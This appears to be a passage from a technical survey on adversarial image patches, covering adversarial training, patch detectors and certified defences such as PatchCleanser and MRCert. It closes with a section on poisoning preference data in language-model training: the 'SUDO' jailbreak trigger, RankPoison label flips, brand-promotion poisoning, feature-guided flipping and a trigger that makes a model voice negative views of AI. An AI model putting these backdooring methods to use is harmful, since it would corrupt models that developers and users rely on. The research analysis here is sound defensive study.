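Adversarial training leaves the picture alone and changes the model. The training program looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has done his worst within a set limit:

minimise over the weights: E[maximum loss over the allowed changes to the picture]

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, apply this to object detectors. Their program repeats these steps:

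1. For each labelled object, decide at random, with a 50% chance, whether to add a square patch. Place it at a random point near the object's centre.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones, compute the gradient of the loss, and keep the half where the gradient is largest.
3. Change the pixels in those squares by up to a quarter of their full range, and every pixel in the picture by up to 4/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
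4. Adjust the detector's weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

The program varies the patch's position on an object because the detector could otherwise learn to use the patch as a clue to where the object is. The program also uses one gradient computation for both the attack and the training, which saves a great deal of time.

The defence depended on the faint noise over the whole picture. Training with patches alone gave an average precision of 35.4% against the person patch of Thys and colleagues, slightly below the 37.3% of an undefended detector. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%.

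Li and colleagues compared PBCAT with earlier defences on Faster R-CNN, using an attacker who knew each defence. Besides the person patch, they tested AdvTexture, a repeating pattern that covers a person's clothing. The table also includes Zheng and colleagues' scores for the same type of detector against patches made without knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | No attack | Fixed patches (Zheng and colleagues) | Adaptive person patch | Adaptive clothing pattern |
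|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 46.4% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 95.9% | 80.6% | 24.1% | 3.9% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 65.8% | 57.1% | 0.3% |
| PatchZero | 96.2% | not tested | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 85.8% | 47.0% | 2.2% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 68.1% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | not tested | 77.6% | 60.2% |

The fixed-patch scores are averages over many attacks, so the size of the drop from one column to the next means little. The change in ranking is more informative. NAPGuard and local gradient smoothing lead on fixed patches but fall behind SAC and Jedi once the attacker knows the defence. Jedi removes regions with unusually irregular detail. The text of the PBCAT paper describes SAC as the best earlier defence against the person patch, excluding those that use adversarial training, but the paper's table gives Jedi a higher score.

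PBCAT is the only defence in this table that remained effective against the clothing pattern, though the paper gives its score as 60.2% in some places and 63.3% in others. Li and colleagues had a stake in this result. No code was available for local gradient smoothing or PatchZero, so they rebuilt both from the published descriptions. They did not test PAD or NutNet, two of the strongest defences in the 2025 comparison.

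The gains also depended on the detector. Against the person patch, PBCAT raised average precision only from 53.9% to 58.0% on FCOS, but from 2.4% to 56.3% on DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Against the clothing pattern, DN-DETR reached only 16.8%. The physical evidence consists of four videos of people in patterned clothing, in which the Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT found the wearer in most frames.

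PBCAT training lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy on unattacked photographs of pedestrians by 0.8 points. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with faint noise alone. It also required a backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features, that had already been trained adversarially. No such backbone was available for the YOLO detectors, so the researchers left them out. After training, PBCAT needs no extra program to inspect each picture, which makes it better suited to live video than PAD.

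### Patches that the defence has not seen

A defence trained on example patches may be worse at detecting patches it has not seen. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained programs to decide whether a picture contains a patch, using one of ten patches at a time. When the test pictures contained the same patch, the best program was right about 99% of the time. When they contained the other nine, a different program did best, with 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Natural image noise, such as random specks, lowered accuracy by another five to six points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the near-perfect scores can give "a false sense of security".

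Even 80% accuracy may be of little use where patches are rare. Suppose a program recognises 80% of patched pictures and 80% of clean ones, and one picture in 1,000 has a patch. Among 100,000 pictures, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 19,980. If the system blanks out part of each flagged picture, most of the pictures it alters will be clean.

Training on more kinds of patch helps some defences more than others. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on part of their collection and tested it on a clothing pattern that the collection did not contain. Average precision rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. In the same test, Ad-YOLO, a detector trained to recognise patches as an extra type of object, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

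Naturalistic patches remain harder to find. The original version of SAC barely improved detection against two kinds of them. Zheng and colleagues found similar fine detail in these patches and in noisy-looking ones, so they reject the common explanation that naturalistic patches go undetected because they lack such detail. They argue that these patches differ statistically from the ones that defences learned to recognise. The improvement after retraining fits this account. But naturalistic patches were also weak attacks. Undefended detectors still reached an average precision of 71% to 73% against them, so a defence had less damage to repair.

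### Why a score needs a stated attacker

A defence's worst-case accuracy is its accuracy under the most damaging patch that the threat model allows:

worst-case accuracy = minimum over all allowed patches ≤ accuracy under the patches actually tried

Every test score in this section is an upper bound on the defence's worst-case score. A score against a fixed set of patches measures protection against only those patches. Even after an adaptive attack, a better search may find a patch that lowers the score further.

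A useful test report therefore states what the attacker knows about the model's weights, the defence's weights and thresholds, and the defence's use of randomness. It also states how the attack obtains a gradient, since that choice alone can decide whether the attack works, as it did in the two-pixel example. It should also describe the effort used, including the number of steps, restarts and pictures. The tester should increase the effort until accuracy stops falling, and check that the adaptive attack does at least as much damage as the fixed patches. If it does less, the attack is faulty, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

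The label "adaptive" is too vague without details of the attack. Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass, but in Li and colleagues' test it kept more than half of its average precision against the person patch. In the digital tests in *Segment and Complete*, the attack ran for 200 steps on each picture, with the patch at a random location. Those scores therefore do not measure how well SAC resists an attacker who can choose the location.

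## Patch defences with a proof, 2020–2026

A certificate is a proof about a single picture: no patch up to a stated size, whatever it looks like and wherever it is, can change the system's correct answer. Let x be a picture with the correct label y, and let A(x) be the set of all pictures an attacker can make from x by replacing the pixels in one region of the permitted size. A certificate for x means that

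D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

D is the whole system, including the defence. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about D, so an adaptive attack within the stated limit cannot succeed.

The guarantee does not cover a larger patch, a second patch, or pictures that fail the check. It also assumes that every pixel outside the patch stays the same, so any shadow a sticker casts must also fit inside the permitted region. Most methods need the correct label to run the check, so developers can certify a labelled test set but not the pictures a camera takes in service.

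### Interval bounds

Chiang and colleagues broke the early smoothing and watermarking defences in a 2020 paper that also proposed the first certified defence against patches. Their defence uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range of possible values. A pixel inside the patch can have any value from 0 to 1, while a pixel outside keeps its actual value. The program works out the lowest and highest output of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a is a patch pixel and b is an outside pixel with the value 0.5, its output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. At the last layer, the program obtains a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each rival. It certifies the picture if this bound is above zero for every rival and every position of the patch.

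The bounds are often much too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for different units depending on the same pixels. Suppose two units always output the same value, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. To limit this problem, Chiang and colleagues used the bounds in the training loss, which favours weights that keep the bounds tight.

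This training method takes so much computation that it works only for small networks and small pictures. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that it reached a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.8% on CIFAR-10 for a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. The certified figure means that no patch within that limit can push the network's accuracy on those test pictures below 30.8%. Watermarking, which came without a proof, had kept 15.6% accuracy against an adaptive attack with a patch of almost the same size.

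### Votes over strips and small receptive fields

Levine and Feizi's method, also from 2020, has a classifier label many narrow strips of the picture separately and returns the label with the most votes. If a strip of width b starts at every column and wraps around at the edge, a patch of width p touches at most p + b − 1 strips. With a 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch and 20-pixel strips, the patch can affect at most 51 of the 224 votes. At worst, the attacker moves all 51 from the correct label to its strongest rival, so a lead of more than 102 votes is safe. For example, if the correct label starts with 165 votes and the rival with 50, the correct label still wins by at least 114 to 101.

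A narrow strip often shows too little of the object to identify it. On ImageNet, strip voting had a clean accuracy of 44.4% and certified 14.0% of the pictures against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

PatchGuard (2021) applies a similar idea within one network, using units with small receptive fields. Along each side of the picture, the number of units that a patch can affect is at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

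Here r is the width of a receptive field, s is the spacing between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, a patch reaches six units in each direction, or 36 in all. Unlike the linear classifier used to explain the toaster patch, defences of this type limit how much a few units can contribute when their evidence is combined, for example by clipping large values.

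PatchGuard raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 26.0%, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. It is less accurate than an ordinary classifier because each of its units, like each of the strips, receives too little of the picture.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser can use any classifier because it hides the patch before the classifier receives the picture. It doesn't know where the patch is, so it uses a set of square masks arranged so that every permitted patch lies completely inside at least one of them. For a picture of width n, a patch of width p and k masks along each side, the spacing s and the mask width m are

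s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of 32 by 32, about 2% of the area, k = 6 gives a spacing of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The first covers every patch that starts between columns 0 and 32, the second covers 33 to 65, and so on. The last covers starting columns up to 192, the furthest right a 32-pixel patch can begin. The same spacing applies vertically, which makes 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

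PatchCleanser then runs as follows:

1. Apply each mask in turn and record the classifier's 36 answers. If they all agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep that mask on and add each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all the answers match the first mask's label, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

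Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a dog "cat". In step 1, the classifier answers "dog" with the one mask that covers the patch and "cat" with the other 35. The program tests the mask that gave "dog" by adding different second masks, one at a time. The patch is still hidden, so the answer should stay "dog" each time. If it does, the program returns "dog", even though 35 of the 36 masks in step 1 gave "cat".

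### The proof

The certificate requires only that the classifier label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which is the same as a single mask. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 distinct pairs and 36 single masks, for a total of 666 predictions.

Assume that a picture with the correct label y meets this condition. The attacker adds any permitted patch, and M is a mask that covers it. The attacked picture and the clean one differ only under M, so they are identical once M is on. Every prediction that uses M, alone or with a second mask, is therefore correct. The program can return a label in three ways:

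- In step 1, it could return a wrong label only if all 36 answers were wrong. The answer with M alone is y, so this cannot happen.
- In step 2, it could return a wrong label z only if some mask A gave z and every second mask also gave z. But A together with M gives y, so A fails the test.
- In step 3, it returns the most common label from step 1. If that label were wrong, M would be one of the masks that disagreed with it. All the answers with M and a second mask are y, so the program would already have returned y in step 2. The label returned in step 3 must therefore be y.

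The program always returns a label, and that label is always y. ∎

### From certified accuracy to residual risk

With a vision transformer (a network that divides the picture into small blocks and relates them to one another), PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defence. Its certified accuracy against a 2% patch was 62.1%. Out of 1,000 test pictures, then:

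| Pictures | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct under every permitted patch | 621 |
| Correct when clean, with no guarantee under attack | 218 |
| Wrong even without an attack | 161 |

A permitted patch can therefore raise the error rate on these pictures from 16.1% to at most 37.9%. Among the pictures that the system labels correctly without a patch, the attack success rate is at most 218/839, or 26%.

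Calculating an expected number of errors from this requires the share of pictures that carry a patch, which no certificate provides. If one picture in 1,000 had a patch, and attackers chose their pictures at random, patches would cause at most about 2 extra errors in 10,000 pictures, compared with 1,610 ordinary ones. An attacker who knows which objects fail the check can attack only those, which raises the limit to 10 errors in 10,000. The 26% is a limit on the average over the test set, so some objects are less protected than others.

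### Pictures that fail the check

One wrong answer among the 666 makes a picture fail the check, but the picture may still be safe from attack. Suppose it fails only because masks A and B together hide too much of the object. The proof for a given patch uses only the pairs that include a mask covering that patch, so if some mask other than A and B covers it, the proof still holds and the attack fails. To succeed, a patch that only A or B covers must still fool the classifier on other masked copies of the picture, so that a wrong label either wins the vote in step 1 or passes the test in step 2.

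*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the pixels. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the system labelled 96.1% of the clean pictures correctly but could certify only 4.8%. A mask near the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. On a smaller network, a single central mask raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and none of the 651 speed-limit pictures passed the certification check.

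The researchers then attacked the pictures, and the ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser still labelled 74.6% of them correctly. Only 4.8% of the pictures had a certificate, so about 70% kept the right label under attack without one. The attack was not strong, because it optimised each patch against the undefended network at one random location. These tests show only that accuracy under the worst permitted patch lies between 4.8% and 74.6%.

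Saxena and colleagues next trained the network on pictures covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing central masks more often. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already used training with masked pictures to improve PatchCleanser on everyday photographs. For the signs, certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell to 93.7%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 74.6% to 85.7%, so most of the gain in certified accuracy came from pictures that were already classified correctly under this attack.

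Certified accuracy poorly predicts how often real attacks will succeed. It assumes the best possible patch within a size limit for each picture, whereas a real attacker may use a weaker patch or one larger than the limit. It also applies only to the test set. PatchCleanser, for example, scored 62.1% on ImageNet but 4.8% on road signs.

### Larger, longer and additional patches

The proof holds only up to an exact patch size. With the masks in the worked example, a patch 33 pixels wide that starts at column 32 is not fully covered by either the first or the second mask, so the proof no longer applies. Developers can use larger masks for larger patches, but these hide more of the object. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels (8% of the picture) and to 20.5% for one of 112 by 112 (25%). Brown and colleagues' patch had to cover about 10%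 of the picture to succeed in about 90% of trials, so a certificate for patches covering 2% would not apply to it.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. On 500 ImageNet pictures, it was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the pixels. It fell to 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area, because the masks then had to cover long, thin strips too. It was 45.8% against two separate 1% squares and 63.2% against a single 2% square. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on stop signs were in several pieces, so a certificate for one patch would not necessarily have covered them.

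Certifying a picture against more patches also takes more computation. For two patches, the classifier has to be right under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that means 66,711 predictions, compared with 666 for one patch.

### Computing cost

On a clean picture, PatchCleanser usually stops after the first 36 predictions, but even that is slow for video. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by splitting the network in two. The first part has small receptive fields and runs once. The program applies the masks to that part's output instead of to the picture, so only the second part runs again for each mask. Moving the split deeper into the network leaves less to repeat, but lowers accuracy because more of the network has small receptive fields.

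The table shows results on ImageNet for a 2% patch, with all speeds measured on the same graphics processor.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Strip voting | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| Strip voting with a vision transformer | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
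| PatchCleanser, fastest version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The 0% in the first row means that nobody has a proof for the undefended network, not that every attack on it succeeds. PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in its own paper, where the network was trained on additional pictures. PatchCURE's fastest version runs almost as fast as the undefended network, but its clean accuracy is 5.4 points lower, and the share of pictures it certifies is about 17 points lower than for the slow versions.

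In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim a better result, a certified accuracy of 75.5% with one round of masking. Their masks overlap so that each possible patch lies inside exactly six of them. If the answers for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

There are two reasons to doubt the claim. By the paper's formula, a 2% patch requires 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 predictions. The voting rule also appears to have a gap. If a patch leaves the correct label on seven masked copies and changes the other 1,169 to "cat", no label appears exactly six times, so the program returns "cat". The paper's four theorems concern the number and placement of the masks and do not rule out this case. Until somebody proves the voting rule sound, the 75.5% should not count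 as a certified accuracy in the same sense as PatchCleanser's.

### Detecting a patch or recovering the label

PatchCleanser offers certified recovery, which means it returns the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection is a weaker goal, since the system may instead raise an alarm. *Minority Reports Defense*, the masking method from 2020, offers certified detection by returning a label only if the classifier gives the same answer under every mask. One mask must cover the patch, so if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under that mask, the answers cannot all agree on a wrong label.

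This condition involves single masks rather than pairs, so more pictures meet it. In the PatchCURE comparison, the method certified 74.3% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch. Its clean accuracy was also 74.3%, more than 9 points below the undefended network's, because masks that hide something important cause false alarms on clean pictures. A version built on PatchCURE certified 64.7% of pictures and processed 196.8 per second.

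An attacker can put up patches just to trigger the alarm and make the system refuse to answer. A refusal may be acceptable at a checkpoint where a guard can look at the picture, but a driverless car has nobody to take over.

### Certifying a picture that may already carry a patch

The certificates described so far start from a picture that the developer knows to be clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses deployed systems, which receive unlabelled pictures that may already have a patch on them.

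If PatchCleanser's check uses the classifier's own answer in place of the correct label, it fails on any successful attack against a picture that PatchCleanser would have certified. The classifier mislabels the unmasked picture but gives the right label when a mask covers the patch, so the answers disagree. PatchCleanser may well return the right label even though the check fails.

A certificate for such a picture has to cover everything that one more patch could do to it. Some of the resulting pictures contain two patches, while one of them is the original clean picture. MRCert therefore uses up to four masks:

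1. If the answer stays the same under every pair of masks, return it. Issue a certificate if it also stays the same under every set of three.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask after which adding any two others changes nothing, and return the label given under that mask. Issue a certificate if some mask passes the same test with any three others added.
3. If no mask passes, look for two masks after which adding any two others changes nothing, and return the label under those two without a certificate. If this fails as well, return the classifier's original answer.

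The certificate guarantees that one further patch cannot change the returned label. Removing an existing patch counts as such a change, so a certified label must match the one the system would return for the clean picture. That label can still be wrong, because a system that misclassifies the clean picture can certify the same mistake on a patched copy.

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE on ImageNet, using patches of 16 by 16 pixels (0.5% of the picture) and 32 by 32. To get attacked pictures, they made one patched version of each of 500 clean ones.

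| Measure | PatchCURE, 16 px | MRCert, 16 px | PatchCURE, 32 px | MRCert, 32 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures: correct | 81.6% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 81.3% |
| Clean pictures: correct and certified | 63.5% | 57.8% | 53.4% | 39.5% |
| Clean pictures: every patched version also certified | impossible | 38.7% | impossible | 15.6% |
| Attacked pictures: correct | 67.6% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 49.0% |
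| Attacks that fooled the undefended network: correct and certified | 0% | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% |

PatchCURE labelled more of the attacked pictures correctly than MRCert did, but it could not certify any label on a picture where the attack had fooled the undefended network. MRCert certified labels on about a quarter to a third of those pictures. An operator could let a machine act on certified labels and send the other pictures to a person, though at the larger patch size the person would have to check most of the attacked pictures.

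MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each. It assumes that the incoming picture has at most one patch, no larger than the size limit. Certifying every patched version of a picture requires meeting the same condition as certifying the clean picture against two patches. PatchCURE could not certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger, so MRCert's guarantee for patched versions also stops at about that size.

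### Object detectors

All the certified accuracies above are for classifiers that give each picture one label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that can give a picture several labels, but these classifiers do not locate the objects. Xiang and Mittal proposed DetectorGuard for object detectors in 2021. Its proof concerns patches meant to hide objects and does not by itself rule out patches that make a detector report false objects.

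Masking is harder to use with detectors because their images often contain small objects. A 64-by-64-pixel mask can completely cover a distant pedestrian, which changes the detector's output even without an attack.

A certificate for a road-sign classifier covers only the reading of a sign that a detector has already found, and its limit on patch size applies to the cropped picture. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, the limit was 20 pixels in a picture 128 pixels wide, or about 12 centimetres on a 75-centimetre-wide sign that fills the crop. The certificate would not have covered the stickers that Wang and colleagues tested against commercial cars, because those were designed to stop the detector from finding the sign.

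## Poisoned preference labels in language-model training, 2023–2026

Preference tuning often uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair labeled to show which response a person preferred. The attacker in this section is a malicious annotator or data supplier who can write these pairs or change their labels. An ordinary chatbot user has much less influence over the data and may have only a rating button.

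Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Best-of-Venom* that many developers use public datasets because preference labels are expensive. One of these datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, takes its labels from votes on Reddit. Hired annotators can also be dishonest. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) modelled a procedure in which a single annotator wrote the prompt and ranked both responses.

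### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in stages. The developer first trains a language model to imitate example responses, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r. The training assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other:

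P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by 2, it is 88%. As with a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, here the human one:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. A common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), includes a penalty if the language model drifts too far from its starting version. A simpler method, best-of-N, samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the language model to imitate it.

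Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and the new responses. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

m = β × [ln(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))]

loss = −ln σ(m)

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and p_ref is the probability that the fixed reference copy gives to it. The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

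### What one flipped pair does

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) write both losses with a label that is 1 if the first response was preferred and −1 if the second was. Flipping the label therefore changes only the sign of the margin.

Before DPO begins, the model and its reference are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever response the label favours. At that point, the gradients from a correctly labelled copy of the pair and a flipped copy cancel out.

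Now suppose that honest data has already raised m to 2. The loss is 0.13 on an honest copy and 2.13 on a flipped one. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a copy changes m, is 0.12 for the honest copy and 0.88 for the flipped one. The flipped copy's effect is about seven times as strong because the loss gives most weight to labels that conflict with the model's predictions.

A few flips still cannot outvote many honest labels on the same kind of pair. If a share f of the copies is flipped, the two pulls balance when

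(1 − f) × (1 − σ(m)) = f × σ(m), which gives σ(m) = 1 − f

With 5% of labels flipped, σ(m) settles at 0.95, so the model keeps the honest preference but is less sure of it. An attacker has more effect on prompts that have no honest labels. If he puts a secret trigger word in his prompts and nobody else uses it, f is 1 for prompts with that word, and by this calculation he can reverse the preference there. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so honest pairs may still weaken the effect. The same reasoning applies to a reward model, with the difference in scores in place of m.

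### Annotator attacks in 2023 and 2024

The experiments from these two years used models with at most 13 billion parameters, which later systems have surpassed. The reported percentages are therefore poor estimates for a current chatbot, but each study exposed a weakness in the earlier tests.

Rando and Tramèr wanted a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but obeys any request containing the word "SUDO". They used about 42,500 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the less harmful of two responses. In a random sample of these, they added "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

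Without poisoning, the smaller reward model gave the safe response the higher score in 73.3% of test pairs with the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut this to 42.5%. Accuracy on pairs without the trigger did not fall. The final language model, trained with PPO, was much harder to corrupt. The trigger worked on harmful requests in general only when at least 5% of the data was poisoned, or about 2,100 conversations, an amount the researchers thought might be impractical for a real attacker. A narrower backdoor, limited to requests about murder, worked at 3%.

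Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, objected that annotators can usually only rank responses, and that a word like "SUDO" is easy to find in a dataset. The attacker in their method, RankPoison, flips labels without touching the text. He wants the model to give longer answers, which cost users more because many providers charge by the token. He chooses the labels in three steps:

1. Find the pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one.
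2. Keep those to which a clean reward model gives the most similar scores, up to 25% of the dataset. Flipping them does the least damage to safety training.
3. From these, flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

After RLHF on data poisoned with RankPoison, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73.1% of test prompts, compared with 57.1% when the attacker flipped a random 5% of labels from step 1. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with RankPoison and to 13.7% with the random flips. Choosing the labels carefully made the attack stronger and harder to notice, but it required access to the whole dataset, which an individual annotator would rarely have.

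Baumgärtner and colleagues also dropped the trigger. Their attacker added new pairs to a public dataset to make a model praise or disparage a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in answers to ordinary prompts. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 model to write poisoned responses close enough to the originals to be hard to detect. They added 3,500 pairs to Stanford Human Preferences, equal to 1% of its size, and 2,000 to Anthropic's preference dataset, HH-RLHF, equal to 4.6% of the part they used.

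On HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models scored the attacker's response above the original winner in 87.8% of cases on average, compared with 22.2% for a clean reward model. On Stanford Human Preferences, the poisoned models did so in 89.8% of cases on average, but a clean model did so in 64.7%, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes better than many Reddit users. The poison therefore added only about 25 percentage points on that dataset.

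### From the reward model to the final model

In RLHF, the attacker can corrupt the scores but cannot write the responses that the language model produces in the last stage. The reward model can therefore reward a harmful response only if the language model produces one.

Best-of-N makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that a poisoned reward model always gives the highest score to the kind of response the attacker wants, and that the language model writes such a response with probability q. With 32 samples per prompt, the number Baumgärtner and colleagues used, the attacker's response wins on a share of prompts equal to

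1 − (1 − q)^32

This is 3% if q is 0.1%, 28% if q is 1% and 81% if q is 5%. The same corrupted reward model can therefore affect almost none of the training data or most of it in one round, depending on what the language model already tends to write.

The attack in *Best-of-Venom* was helped by also putting the attacker's responses into the supervised fine-tuning data, which raises q. *Best-of-Venom* reports that one round of best-of-N could double the frequency of the responses the attacker wanted in most experiments, and that further rounds generally raised it again. Training the language model and the reward model on separate data weakened the attack, as the calculation would suggest.

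Measurements on the reward model can therefore mislead in both directions:

| Poisoned data | Reward model | Final language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 4% with trigger | Prefers the safe response in 30.4% of pairs with the trigger | No general backdoor |
| Rando and Tramèr, 5% with trigger | Prefers the safe response in 28.2% of pairs with the trigger | General backdoor |
| Wang and colleagues, 5% chosen by RankPoison | Prefers the longer response in 50.2% of pairs, up from 41.5% | Answers 36% longer on average |
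| Wang and colleagues, 5% random flips | Prefers the safe response in 69.9% of pairs, as before | Harmful answers up from 7.4% to 13.7% |

The first two reward models are almost equally corrupt, but only the second corrupted the language model trained with it. Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poisoning makes the reward model more confident in its errors and also adds triggered prompts to the PPO stage, which gives the language model more chances to learn harmful answers that score highly. In the last row, a reward model that looked as safe as the clean one led to nearly twice as many harmful answers. Testing only the reward model can therefore miss an attack that succeeds or flag one that fails.

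Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, refined the choice of labels to flip. They trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to find 32 features related to safety. Some of these are active in safe responses, such as refusals of harmful requests, and others in unsafe ones. Each pair receives a score:

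score = (safe − unsafe activity) / length of chosen response − (safe − unsafe activity) / length of rejected response

The first bracket refers to the chosen response and the second to the rejected one. The attacker flips the pairs with the highest scores, which contribute most to safety training. Shi and colleagues report that flipping a few pairs sharply lowered the reward model's safety score but barely affected its score for ordinary chat. They tested new reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, so the result does not show how a language model trained with them would behave.

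Choosing which examples to poison seems to matter less when the attacker has a trigger. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the conversations with the largest difference in harmfulness, their reward-model attack did somewhat worse than random selection at a 0.5% poisoning rate and better at 3%, with little difference overall. One possible reason, based on the calculation for flipped pairs, is that honest labels counteract flipped ones much less when there is a trigger, so the attacker gains less by choosing the most influential pairs.

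### Attacks on DPO

DPO looks like an easier target because the language model trains directly on text that the attacker can supply. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) by attacking several models of about 7 billion parameters, with and without a trigger. They reported that a backdoor needed a much smaller share of poisoned data under DPO than in earlier work on PPO.

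*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested many models against a common set of attacks on preference data, whereas earlier studies had each used their own data, goal and measure. Some attacks aimed to insert a chosen name into the model's answers, and others to make the answers worse in a particular respect, such as helpfulness, when a trigger appeared. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoning ratio, so each doubling of the ratio added about the same amount to the effect, and there is no obvious threshold below which an operator can ignore poisoning.

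Nika and colleagues approached the question mathematically. They asked how few pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset so that the trained model's behaviour differs from a target behaviour by at most ε:

minimise the number of added pairs, subject to: distance between trained and target behaviour ≤ ε

For DPO, the bounds depend on the size of the clean dataset and on the parameters of the target and reference models. The results suggest that the further the target is from the reference, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference compared with RLHF. An attacker may therefore find it easy to move a DPO-trained model slightly but harder to move it far. The proofs assume a simplified model and an attacker who knows everything about the setting and can construct almost any preference pair, so they show which quantities matter but not how many poisoned pairs it would take to attack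 a commercial chatbot.

An October 2026 test also complicates the view that DPO is easy to poison. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) mainly studied poisoned data that raises a model's benchmark scores, which tempts developers to use it. In one experiment, they adapted the *PoisonBench* training procedure and ran DPO on HH-RLHF pairs, 10% of them poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response expressed an unrequested negative view of AI, while the rejected response gave similar information without that view.

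| Model | Prefers the poisoned response in training pairs, before → after | Writes a negative response to new AI prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

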